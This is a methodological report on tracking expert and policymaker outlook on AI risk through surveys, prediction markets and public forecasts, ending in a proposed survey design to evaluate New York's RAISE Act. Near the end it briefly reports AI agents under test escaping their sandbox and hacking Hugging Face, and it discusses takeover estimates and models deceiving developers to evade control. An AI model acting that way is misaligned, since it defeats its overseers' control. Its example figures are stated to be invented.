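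The survey's timing makes ChatGPT a plausible cause, because few other events that year could have reached so many officials with no special interest in technology. But the survey has no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, so it can't isolate ChatGPT's effect. The same twelve months brought image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, the more capable GPT-4, and rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google. On 30 May 2023, in the middle of the second wave, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

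The organisers could test whether that statement had an effect by comparing officials who answered before 30 May with those who answered later. If the later group was no more pessimistic, the statement probably did not cause much of the shift. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who reply late may be busier or less interested in the subject.

Two waves also can't show whether officials were already becoming more pessimistic before ChatGPT. An earlier survey with the same questions would help. CivicPulse surveyed 690 local officials in October 2020 for Horowitz and Kahn's *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), but the study measured attitudes to adopting particular uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. An official can approve of self-driving buses and still expect AI to harm the country, so these answers can't serve as an earlier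 wave.

The second wave closed four months before President Biden's executive order on AI so, like the 2023 AI Impacts wave, it could serve only as a baseline for judging the order.

### A poll over lunch in Geneva

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, describes a poll of about 100 guests at a lunch. Using an audience-voting app, the guests answered three questions: how they felt that day about AI's future and its impact on humanity, how their outlook on that impact had changed over the previous year, and which single word best described their outlook.

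The poll apparently took place at the ITU's *AI Governance Dialogue Roundtable Lunch* (2025), a two-hour, in-person, invitation-only event on 10 July. The lunch was part of a governance meeting within the AI for Good summit, which brought together ministers, senior officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. So even if every guest answered honestly, the result would not reflect the views of policymakers alone.

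The ITU published the answers as an image and called the poll an informal attempt to capture the participants' mood. That description is fair. If most participants said they had become more optimistic, an evaluator would learn that the people in the room felt encouraged, or wanted to appear so. People who had lost faith in international AI governance would be less likely to attend a lunch about it, and those who did attend answered during a summit that promotes the benefits of AI.

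A larger poll would have the same problems. The question about the past year also relied on people remembering their earlier opinions, though asking for their current view first should have reduced response substitution.

The ITU had tried a better way to measure change a year earlier. *AI Governance Day* describes a poll in which participants rated their agreement with ten statements, five about AI and five about its governance, at the start and end of a morning of discussions. This method did not rely on memory, but it measured the effect of a morning's discussion rather than a year's policy. People could also arrive late or leave early, so it would be safe to compare only the answers of those who responded both times.

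The scales could also cause confusion because, according to the ITU's chart captions, statements about AI were rated from 1 to 5 and those about governance from 0 to 5. An average of 3 is therefore neutral on the first scale but slightly positive on the second. If the ITU put the ten statements to its guests every year on fixed scales, it would have a small trend series of its own, though only for people who attend its meetings.

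### Other ways to follow officials

Repeated surveys of officials are practical. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025) draws on three nationally representative surveys of local officials, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. These surveys covered political polarisation, but an organiser could add a few AI questions to a similar series for much less than the cost of a new survey. Having waves only five and eight months apart would also make it easier to tell which events came before a change.

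The results also suggest that such questions should specify a place. In the latest wave, 89% of officials were concerned about the effects of polarisation on the country, but far fewer reported the same problem locally. If officials think about AI similarly, national news could worsen their view of the country without changing their view of their own town. An evaluator of a state law would probably learn more from officials' views of their own towns.

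Surveys of AI use are a poor substitute for surveys of outlook. NYSAC's *New Research*, from an association of New York counties, reports that a third of 52 local officials said their municipalities already used AI tools. They were most comfortable with internal uses and with giving residents information. A mayor may be happy with a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection and still expect AI to damage democracy.

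Consultations reach more governments, but they measure priorities. ITU (2026) describes over 1,500 written submissions to a global consultation on AI governance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (developing the skills and resources to deal with AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This does not show that governments were less worried about safety, because officials who feel unprepared, as most of the local US officials did, might reasonably want expertise before they write safety rules.

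### What legislators did

Some evaluators might prefer to count bills, because a politician can say in a survey that AI needs regulation without doing anything about it. Hatz and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191, up 440% from about 35 the year before. Bills and stated support for regulation both rose, although the people introducing the bills were not the local officials who answered the survey.

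The legislative calendar probably explains part of the increase. Unpassed bills in Congress expire every two years, and 2023 was the first year of a new Congress, when members often reintroduce old proposals. Texas and three other states hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their legislators had little chance to introduce bills in 2022. An evaluator could allow for this by comparing 2023 with 2021, or by calculating AI bills as a share of all bills.

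Even a corrected count of bills would measure how much attention legislators gave to AI, not what they expected from it, since a bill might restrict AI, fund it or set up a committee to study it. The count also wouldn't show how many legislators held a given view, because one enthusiastic legislator can introduce ten bills even if a hundred worried colleagues introduce none.

Policymakers' stated views differed most from their behaviour when it came to passing regulation. Most local officials wanted government to regulate AI in 2023, but only 14 of the 191 state bills became law that year. Across both survey waves, 57% of local officials thought their own government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so many apparently wanted someone else to regulate it. Governments elsewhere had also been slow to act. *AI Governance Day* reports an ITU survey in which 85% of responding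 member states had not yet established AI regulations.

The subjects of the new state laws were closer to what local officials feared. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six states limited its use in profiling people, and three addressed AI-generated content or deepfakes in political advertising. These laws fit the increases in surveillance and misinformation that officials widely expected. But 56% of officials also expected AI to make war between great powers more likely, which a state legislature can do very little to prevent. Judging legislators' fears only by the laws they passed would miss their fears about dangers outside their control.

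Speeches in parliament could fill some of these gaps. Official transcripts name each speaker, so a researcher can follow the same politician for years without asking them to fill in a survey. The simplest method is to count how often members mention AI, but that has the same weakness as counting bills, because a speech about AI curing diseases counts as much as one about AI causing a catastrophe. Software that scores the emotional tone of words can make a different mistake. If a minister says that a new law will protect the public from "dangerous" AI and "catastrophic" accidents, the software might score the statement as fearful, even though the minister is expressing confidence in the government.

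A more careful researcher would have people read a random sample of speeches and record any outlook the speaker expressed on benefits, catastrophe, timing or how well governments will cope. These readers should not know the date of a speech, because expecting politicians to sound more worried after a famous accident could bias what they record. The results would still describe only what politicians chose to say in public. An opposition member has a reason to call a safety law inadequate, and the minister who wrote it has a reason to call it a success, even if both would give the same chance of a catastrophe in an anonymous survey.

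## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and public statements

A government can propose a safety law, weaken it and pass it between two yearly surveys. Figures from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as the Metaculus forecasts that Horn checked in 2023, can change on any day in between.

Metaculus users enter a probability and can revise it whenever they like. The site combines their answers into a community forecast, usually a median that gives recent answers more weight, and scores each user when the question resolves. On a prediction market, people bet instead. Manifold, which runs on play money, lets anyone create a question for others to trade on. A "yes" share pays 100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 implies a forecast of 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to profit by buying at 20, and their purchase pushes the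 price up.

A single forecast or trade can move these figures, so they can show changes that a yearly survey would miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a market's estimated chance of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% when the US Secretary of War tried to designate the AI company a national security risk. It then recovered to 83%. Surveys taken before the fall and after the recovery would have shown only a 7-point drop.

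A figure updated daily can still include old opinions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that one user gave a 5% chance that the US would pass a law regulating AI before 2026. In early December 2025, that forecast was six months old and the platform's consensus was 1%.

### When the figure stops measuring outlook

The people contributing to a forecast can change without any announcement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who entered a forecasting survey, mostly after seeing it on X or in a newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047. If a newsletter sent a few hundred such respondents to a Metaculus question about timing, the forecast date could move years earlier in a week, even if no existing user changed their mind.

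When hardly anyone trades in a market, its prices can stay the same even if opinion changes. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which covers laws imposing safety requirements on AI models, had four traders. In December 2025 its prices implied a 69% chance of such a law before 2029 and a 66% chance before 2030. These are inconsistent, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. The market also implied a 34% chance of a law before 2026, with two weeks left. All these prices were the same as in April. An evaluator might take the unchanged prices for stable opinion, when nobody was trading.

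Traders have little reason to correct a bad price on a question that won't be resolved for many years. Suppose a market says there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and a trader is certain there won't be one. She can buy a "no" share for 80 cents and collect $1 in ten years, a return of about 2.3% a year. If she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, she should invest there instead. Betting "no" would earn her more only if the market's estimate rose above about 39%.

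Prediction markets on extinction have a worse problem, because nobody could collect on a "yes" share. A trader who cares only about winnings should bet against extinction even if she thinks it has a 50% chance, since her bet pays off in every future where she can spend the money. A low price is therefore not evidence that traders think extinction is unlikely.

Question writers often avoid this problem by asking about something they can settle sooner, such as a later forecast, a survey result or one person's judgment. Each substitute has its own weaknesses.

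### Betting on another forecast

In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that the US would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) asked whether that figure would rise within eleven days. The question opened and closed on 18 August, and 46 forecasters, possibly including bots, gave a 30% chance of a rise. It resolved "no" on 29 August.

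The question required a figure above 35%, so an unchanged forecast would count as "no". The 30% therefore doesn't mean that forecasters expected a fall. For example, if there was a 40% chance of no change, and rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of a rise was 30%. The result also shows only that the forecast had not gone up by 29 August, not that the prospects for safety checks had worsened.

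The short deadline lets forecasters quickly learn how they did, but it rewards them for predicting other users. Someone who thinks the real chance of a mandate is 60% should still answer "no" if she expects everyone else to stay at 35%.

The longer-term forecast did fall later, and it stood at 25% on Metaculus in early November 2025. The fall doesn't show whether users had become more worried about AI, because they were forecasting only what the government would do. An evaluator could still use the figure to correct for pricing in.

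Newer forecasts cover a shorter period. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers only 2026, and stood at 21% that July, with 820 forecasters. President Trump signed an order on AI testing that year (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*), but an order counts only if it introduces a new safety requirement for private developers or deployers. The Metaculus page listed a "watered down" order as a reason for a lower forecast. One reader of Astral Codex Ten gave estimates for the question ranging from 5% to 80%, depending on how the judges read the criteria.

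### Betting on a survey result

Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* is a market on P(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes a disaster such as human extinction. The creator promised to average all surveys conducted in 2025, weighted by sample size. Surveys had to ask specifically about extinction caused by AI, and the creator would exclude any with major flaws after discussion or a vote in the comments. If there were no surveys, the creator would void the market, though they might question people at random at a machine-learning conference.

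The creator did so at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. In *My hobby*, nablatheta reports that the answers from 21 people had a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. The market's rules were unclear about which figure counted. In January 2026, the creator chose the mean, arguing that it would be odd to take a weighted mean of medians, and planned to resolve the market at 18.7% if nobody pointed out another survey within a few weeks. In February, the market was still at 19% and had not resolved.

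Using the mean instead of the median almost doubled the answer. The choice of surveys could have mattered as much. If someone had found a suitable survey of 2,000 researchers with a mean of 9%, the weighted average would have been 9.1%, and the 21 people at ICLR would hardly have affected it. But weighting by size does not correct a biased sample. A comment on a similar Manifold market describes a poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at another conference, which gave an average of 32%. These people were unusually interested in the danger, and about half of them chose the range 0–20%, which the commenter counted as 10%. If most of that half meant a figure near zero, counting them as 10% raised the average by almost 5 points.

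The market would have been a poor tracker even with a perfect survey. Its price was 20% in April 2025, with 57 traders, and 19% in February 2026, with 59. The price reflected what a few dozen traders thought the creator would count, and they had little to gain by correcting it. A trader certain that the answer would be 10% could buy "no" shares at 81 and receive 90, a return of 11%.

### Betting on a judge

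In 2023, a Manifold user called tailcalled asked whether the world would seem to be handling existential risk from AI seriously by the end of 2026. Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously by the end of 2026?* sets out four conditions:

- The leading AI companies openly treat existential risk as a central concern.
- Someone makes progress on stopping a lone actor from building dangerous AI, for example through an international organisation.
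- Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist and a sceptic about the danger, changes his mind or loses influence there.
- Companies and policymakers learn from an essay about dangers that trial and error can't fix.

The creator, tailcalled, also promised to try to judge by the level of risk implied by these conditions, even if their own opinion of the danger changed. A user asked what would happen if safety researchers were still dissatisfied. Tailcalled replied that the market would resolve "no" if the researchers showed that the conditions had severe gaps. It would resolve "yes" if they only convinced tailcalled that AI was more dangerous than it had seemed, because the conditions had been written for the earlier estimate.

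The promise also applies in the other direction. A reader of tailcalled's post announcing the market asked whether strong evidence that AI was less dangerous, combined with sufficiently cautious development, would count as "yes". Tailcalled said it would not, but might change the title to make the criteria clearer.

Without this rule, the judge's level of alarm could decide a question about policy. Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance that companies and governments will meet the conditions. A frightening paper then appears, and traders see a 25% chance that it will lead the judge to demand more. The price should fall to 30%, even though nobody expects any company or government to behave differently. An evaluator would see a loss of confidence in policy, when traders had only changed their view of how alarmed the judge might be. The same can happen when a survey asks experts each year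 whether governments are doing "enough".

Under the rule, gaps in the conditions are hard to distinguish from new facts about the danger. If AI becomes cheap enough to build in secret, an international organisation may no longer be able to stop a lone actor, and a judge could reasonably call that a gap or a new fact. A fixed standard can also go out of date, so a "yes" would mean that the world had done what tailcalled asked for in 2023, but not necessarily that it was safe. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025, which may satisfy the condition about him even if nobody there takes the risk more seriously.

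The market was at 23% in November 2025, with 43 traders. In June 2026, tailcalled's list of markets in *Manifold Creator* showed it still open at 14%, with 47 traders. We should expect some of that fall as the deadline approaches. The deadline is now less than four weeks away.

Some markets are designed to track one person's outlook. Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* resolves to its creator's estimate, so traders should forecast any change of mind. But the creator later widened the definition of doom beyond extinction to include other futures without long and enjoyable lives, so the final answer could rise even if the creator's outlook stayed the same.

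### When well-known people change their minds

In November 2026, several prominent people announced that they expected powerful AI much sooner than they had before. On 13 November, the podcaster Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

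Patel was describing his old view from memory, but he had also stated it in a July 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast, where he suggested a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. That was a different milestone, so it is impossible to say how many years his forecast moved, but it seems clear that it became much earlier. The change concerns only timing, so an evaluator should not record it as growing fear of catastrophe.

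Patel's essay gives his reasons, which most surveys don't collect. He cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics and METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled within a year. None of his main reasons is a law, which is evidence that AI progress rather than regulation changed his mind.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) reported the three-year warning but left out the coin-flip estimate and its condition. A few days later, Christiano said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026) that the risk over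 the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

The condition matters when comparing these figures with Christiano's earlier ones. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a deadline, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it. He suggested perhaps 50% with no policy effort at all. That second figure is the closer comparison with the coin flip, so his probability is about the same, and the change is in how soon he expects the danger. Comparing the coin flip with the 22% would wrongly suggest that his estimate had more than doubled. He also said in 2023 that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, so small changes in his figures mean very little.

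### Why announcements are a biased sample

People are more likely to announce that they have changed their minds than that they haven't. Suppose that of 100 experts, 15 move their forecasts for advanced AI earlier, 10 move them later and 75 don't change them. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second announce the change, and nobody else says anything, the public will hear from nine people who moved earlier and two who moved later. Experts will appear to be shifting sharply towards earlier dates, even though three-quarters of them haven't changed their forecasts.

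Some unchanged views do become public, usually because someone asks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel had invited him to debate someone who expected superintelligence in 2027.

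Announcements also come in clusters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, links many of November's new forecasts to the METR report and complains that many of these changes should have come months earlier. If he is right, the dates of the announcements reflect when people felt ready to speak, which could be long after the evidence arrived. An analyst could then easily make the mistake of attributing November's changes to a law passed in October.

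Lists of public estimates don't solve these problems. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that people use different definitions and often give no time limit. Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* has a rule for turning phrases into numbers, which counts calling survival a "tossup" as 50%. The rule would turn Christiano's coin flip into 50% but lose his condition about the speed of development. It would also treat a takeover as extinction, which he did not say was certain to follow.

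The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to a systematic record. Its named forecasters planned to publish updates every quarter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed, which few people would announce on their own. But news still affected the schedule. The group rushed out *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November in response to METR's findings, and the headline result was for a different milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

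To build a record that an evaluator could use, researchers would choose a list of people in advance, including sceptics and people who rarely speak in public. They would ask everyone the same questions on fixed dates, with the same definitions, time limits and assumptions about government action. They would record the exact answers and count "no change" and "no reply" as results. They would also note when and why each person says they changed their mind, and keep unscheduled announcements separate from the regular answers.

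## How to evaluate a law over its first year

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an evaluator who starts now can still survey experts first. The evaluation would have six steps:

1. Register the main question, and the rule for interpreting the result, before anyone answers.
2. In December 2026, ask a random sample of AI researchers about a risk the Act targets and a similar risk it does not touch.
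3. In the same survey, ask for the targeted risk with and without the Act.
4. In December 2027, put the same questions to the same people and to a fresh sample.
5. Ask everyone whose answers changed for a short reason.
6. Compare the result with what companies and the state did that year.

All the survey results used below to illustrate these steps are invented.

### What the Act requires

The official text from the New York State Senate places most duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change to it within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. All frontier developers must report a critical safety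 incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

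- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

None of these duties limits how dangerous a model may be, so the Act can reduce these risks only indirectly. A company may test more carefully if it has to publish the results, and the state may notice a pattern of incidents early enough to act. The Act is unlikely to have much effect on job losses or deepfakes.

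Even the New York law's effect on catastrophic risk may be small, because developers were already doing much of what it requires. The legislature found that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily. California's similar law has been in force since January 2026 and Illinois's starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White note that California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so one thing New York adds is faster reporting.

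New York is also still hiring people to run the system. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the oversight office's first full-time hire in September. The attorney general set up an enforcement unit only in November, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

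### Choosing the questions and the people

The main question can ask how likely it is that an incident meeting the Act's definition will happen within the next ten years. Each wave should ask about the ten years after it is conducted, rather than the period up to a fixed end date.

The comparison risk should respond to the same AI news but fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the organisers could ask about incidents of the same size caused by AI that a federal agency, such as the military, is using lawfully. But if the Act leads companies to build safer models, the agencies that buy those models will benefit too, and the comparison will understate the Act's effect.

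Some experts have a stake in how the law is judged. The governor is bringing together more than 80 researchers in a new state centre to test AI systems, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The organisers should separately report the answers of these researchers, anyone who campaigned for or against the Act, and anyone who works for a company it covers.

Respondents should answer the two risk questions, in random order, before they read a one-page summary of the Act, because the summary might influence their answers. They should then estimate the targeted risk with and without the Act. The summary could still influence answers a year later, because some researchers will learn from it that the Act exists. The fresh sample in December 2027 will not have read it, so the organisers can compare that sample with the returning researchers to check whether the summary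 or attrition has affected the returning group's answers.

Little time is left for the first wave. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, with answers from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and two other groups. A survey that slow would continue well past 1 January. Grace and colleagues needed less than three weeks, but they had a list of researchers ready. Finishing a few weeks late would not ruin the baseline, because the Act has been law since 2025 and researchers who follow policy have already taken it into account. It matters more that the survey finishes before respondents see how companies and the state behave under the Act.

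### Fixing the rule in advance

The organisers could register this rule:

- The main result is the average change in the targeted risk minus the average change in the comparison risk, among people who answered both times.
- If the whole 95% confidence interval is below zero, outlook on the targeted risk improved relative to the comparison.
- If the whole interval is above zero, it got worse.
- If the interval includes zero, the survey found no clear change.

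Without a rule like this, an organiser could probably make the Act look good or bad by choosing between means and medians, or between academics and company researchers.

### Comparing with a risk the Act does not touch

| Invented averages | December 2026 | December 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the Act targets | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
| Comparison risk | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Difference in changes | | | −3 points |

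The comparison risk rose by 5 points. If the targeted risk had risen as much without the Act, it would have reached 23%. It reached 20%, so the Act's estimated effect is −3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Without the comparison, the rise in the first row would look like evidence that experts had become more pessimistic and the Act had failed.

The estimate assumes that both risks would otherwise have moved alike, which could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The comparison risk rose by 5 points, or a third of its starting value. If the targeted risk would also have risen by a third, it would have reached 24%, and the estimated effect would be −4 points. The organisers should specify in the registered rule which version they will use.

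AI news can break the assumption by changing estimates of one risk and not the other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents being tested in July 2026 got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. News like this would probably raise estimates of the targeted risk, which includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but it has little bearing on lawful use by federal agencies. Suppose such an incident in 2027 added 4 points to the estimate of the targeted risk alone. That estimate would end the year at 24% instead of 20%, and the difference in changes would be +1. The Act would seem to have raised the risk, even though it had lowered it by 3 points.

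News about what AI can do may have the same effect. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already could in April 2025. An expert who learned this between two waves might have raised their estimate of a biological attack fivefold without changing their view of military AI.

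The bias can also favour the Act. If a military AI system killed civilians in 2027, the comparison risk would rise, and the Act would look better than it was.

The organisers would need several earlier survey waves to check whether the two risks usually move together, and an evaluation that starts this month will have only one. They can partly make up for this by asking about two or three comparison risks. If the result changes sign depending on which comparison risk they use, they should not put much weight on it.

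### Checking the result with paired forecasts

The answers with and without the Act help show whether the Act explains the −3 points. In both cases, respondents should assume that California's and Illinois's laws are in force, because the comparison risk alone can't separate the effect of New York's law from that of another law that starts at about the same time.

| Invented averages for the targeted risk | December 2026 | December 2027, if the Act explains the result | December 2027, if something else does |
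|---|---|---|---|
| With the Act | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Without the Act | 19% | 24% | 21% |
| Gap | 1 point | 4 points | 1 point |

In the first version of December 2027, experts think the risk would have risen by 5 points without the Act, as much as the comparison risk did. The gap has grown by 3 points, which matches the difference in changes. In the second version, the difference in changes is still −3, but experts give the Act no more credit than before. Something else, such as better defences against cyberattacks, must have held down the targeted risk.

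In the first version, the difference in changes also leaves out part of the Act's expected effect. By December 2027, experts believe the Act lowers the risk by 4 points, but they already expected 1 of those points a year earlier, so the difference in changes is only 3. The organisers should therefore publish the gap itself as well as the change in it.

Asking respondents why their estimates changed provides another check. In the second wave, they should give their new estimates before they see their old ones, so that they don't just repeat them. The survey can then show both and ask for a sentence or two explaining the difference. It should also offer the answer "my view has not really changed", because many differences will be noise and people may invent reasons for them. This question should come before the summary of the Act, or respondents may name the Act only because they have just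 read about it.

### Combining outlook with the law's outputs

The organisers should also decide in advance what would count as the Act delivering its outputs. The test might be that, by December 2027, every large developer has published a framework covering the topics the Act lists, and every new frontier model has come with a summary of its risk assessments. Anyone can check both on the companies' websites.

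Incident reports are less useful. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Act also defines an incident narrowly. If a hack like the one in July injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could easily receive no reports in the first year, and outsiders would not know whether the reason was safe models, a high threshold or companies not reporting incidents.

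Here "better" and "worse" refer to the difference in changes:

| | Outlook better | Outlook worse |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs delivered | The Act may have helped | The Act may have failed, or revealed hidden dangers |
| Outputs not delivered | Something else probably helped | The Act has not had a proper trial |

The top-left result is the most favorable to the Act, but it does not prove that the Act succeeded, because companies would probably have published most of these documents anyway, under California's law or by choice. The case for the Act is stronger if the gap between the paired forecasts has also grown and respondents mention something specific to New York, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

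The top-right result is the easiest to misread. Suppose a company's risk assessment reveals that its new model can give useful help with a biological weapon. Experts raise their estimate of the targeted risk from 18% to 26%, but think it would have been 30% if the company had kept this secret. The Act has made them more pessimistic by giving them accurate information, but they also value the Act more, as shown by the gap growing from 1 point to 4. If the gap had stayed at 1 point or shrunk, the organisers could conclude that the documents had not persuaded experts that the Act was useful.

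In the bottom left, the outlook has improved although companies have not done what the Act requires. Something other than the Act probably caused the improvement, perhaps a technical advance or another state's law. Companies may have become more careful because they feared enforcement, but a company that feared enforcement would probably have published its framework.

In the bottom-right case, the most likely explanation is that the state did not enforce the Act, and its oversight office may have been too small to do so. This would be a reason to criticise New York, but only weak evidence about whether the same rules would work if a state enforced them. The organisers could repeat the survey a year later, once the office has more staff.

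The December 2027 wave will also come too early to show how experts react to the incident reports. The oversight office must summarise them, without naming companies, in an annual report due from January 2028. A short third wave in the spring could repeat the main questions after experts have read the report.

### Preventing a regulator from managing sentiment

If legislators judge a regulator by experts' outlook, the regulator has a reason to improve that outlook whether or not AI becomes safer. New York's oversight office would be well placed to do so. It alone receives the incident reports, it decides what else is relevant enough to include in its annual report, and it must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or trade secrets. The office could make the survey misleading by holding a reassuring briefing in November and saving bad news for January. It could also interpret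 the definition of an incident so narrowly that companies report almost nothing, which would make the survey misleading and could also make the public less safe.

The survey's organisers should be independent of the office, the governor and the companies. A university paid by the office would not be independent enough, because the Act makes large developers cover the office's costs, so the companies would indirectly fund the survey. The organisers should ask the same questions in each wave. They can register the exact dates of the second wave in a sealed file, so that nobody can time announcements around it.

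Publishing the questions and the anonymised answers lets other people find mistakes. The error in LEAP's question about progress scenarios became widely known after *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described it on the EA Forum, and the institute corrected its report. But the organisers should not publish the baseline answers until the second wave has closed, because experts who could look up the baseline average might move their own answers towards it. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the chatbot trial and each other's forecasts, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range.

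Respondents can also manipulate the result. A researcher who supports the Act might exaggerate the gap between the paired forecasts to protect the Act, and an opponent might report no gap. No safeguard fully prevents this, but respondents will be less tempted if legislators treat the survey as one piece of evidence and do not tie the office's budget to the result.

### Sample size and cost

A result can be statistically significant by luck, so the organisers need enough people to have a good chance of detecting a real effect. For an 80% chance, the number of matched respondents is roughly:

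n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the effect the organisers want to detect, and s is the standard deviation across individuals of the difference between their changes on the two risks. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that answers to each question have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 between waves. Suppose also that changes in the two risks have a correlation of 0.5. Then s is about 19.4 points, and detecting a 3-point effect takes about 330 people who answer both times. The 95% confidence interval around a result of −3 would be about −5.1 to −0.9. If changes in the two risks were uncorrelated, the organisers would need about 650 people, which is another reason to choose a comparison risk for which estimates respond to the same news.

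If two-thirds of the panel returns, as in LEAP, the organisers should start with about 500 people. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that means inviting about 3,300. A fresh sample of 300 in December 2027 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points between returning researchers and new ones, but a smaller difference could easily be missed. A larger sample would not correct for news that changes experts' estimates of one risk and not the other.

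The survey would collect 1,130 responses: 500 at the start, then 330 from returning participants and 300 from new ones. AI Impacts offered participants $50, and the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers forecasters $200 for completing at least 80% of the projects over six months. At $100 per response, payments would cost $113,000. Staff to write the questions, chase replies and analyse the results might bring the total to about $300,000, though this is a rough guess. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel of AI experts, which covers far more questions than this survey would.

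Adding the questions to an existing panel would be much cheaper. A survey of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both of LEAP's matched waves would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 3.3 points, if their answers were equally noisy.

### When not to run it

A 3-point effect would be large for this law. The best crux in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was worth little more than a point, and New York's transparency law adds to one that California already has. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 2,940 matched respondents, more than the 2,778 people who answered the largest AI Impacts survey even once.

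The organisers could run a small survey of about 50 experts this month to check whether the full survey is likely to detect an effect. They would ask the experts how much the Act would lower the targeted risk if every company complied and the state enforced it well. If the average answer is half a point, even a perfect first year would probably not produce a change the full survey could detect. The organisers should then drop the comparison of waves, and perhaps keep a small set of paired forecasts with reasons, to learn why experts expect so little.

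The survey is also a waste of money if nobody will use the result. New York has at least one use for it, because the oversight office's annual report must include any changes to the Act that the office recommends. Results from December 2027 could inform the first report if the office publishes it a few months into 2028. But if legislators only want to know whether companies are obeying the Act, they do not need experts' forecasts, because a researcher can read the frameworks and risk summaries in a few weeks.
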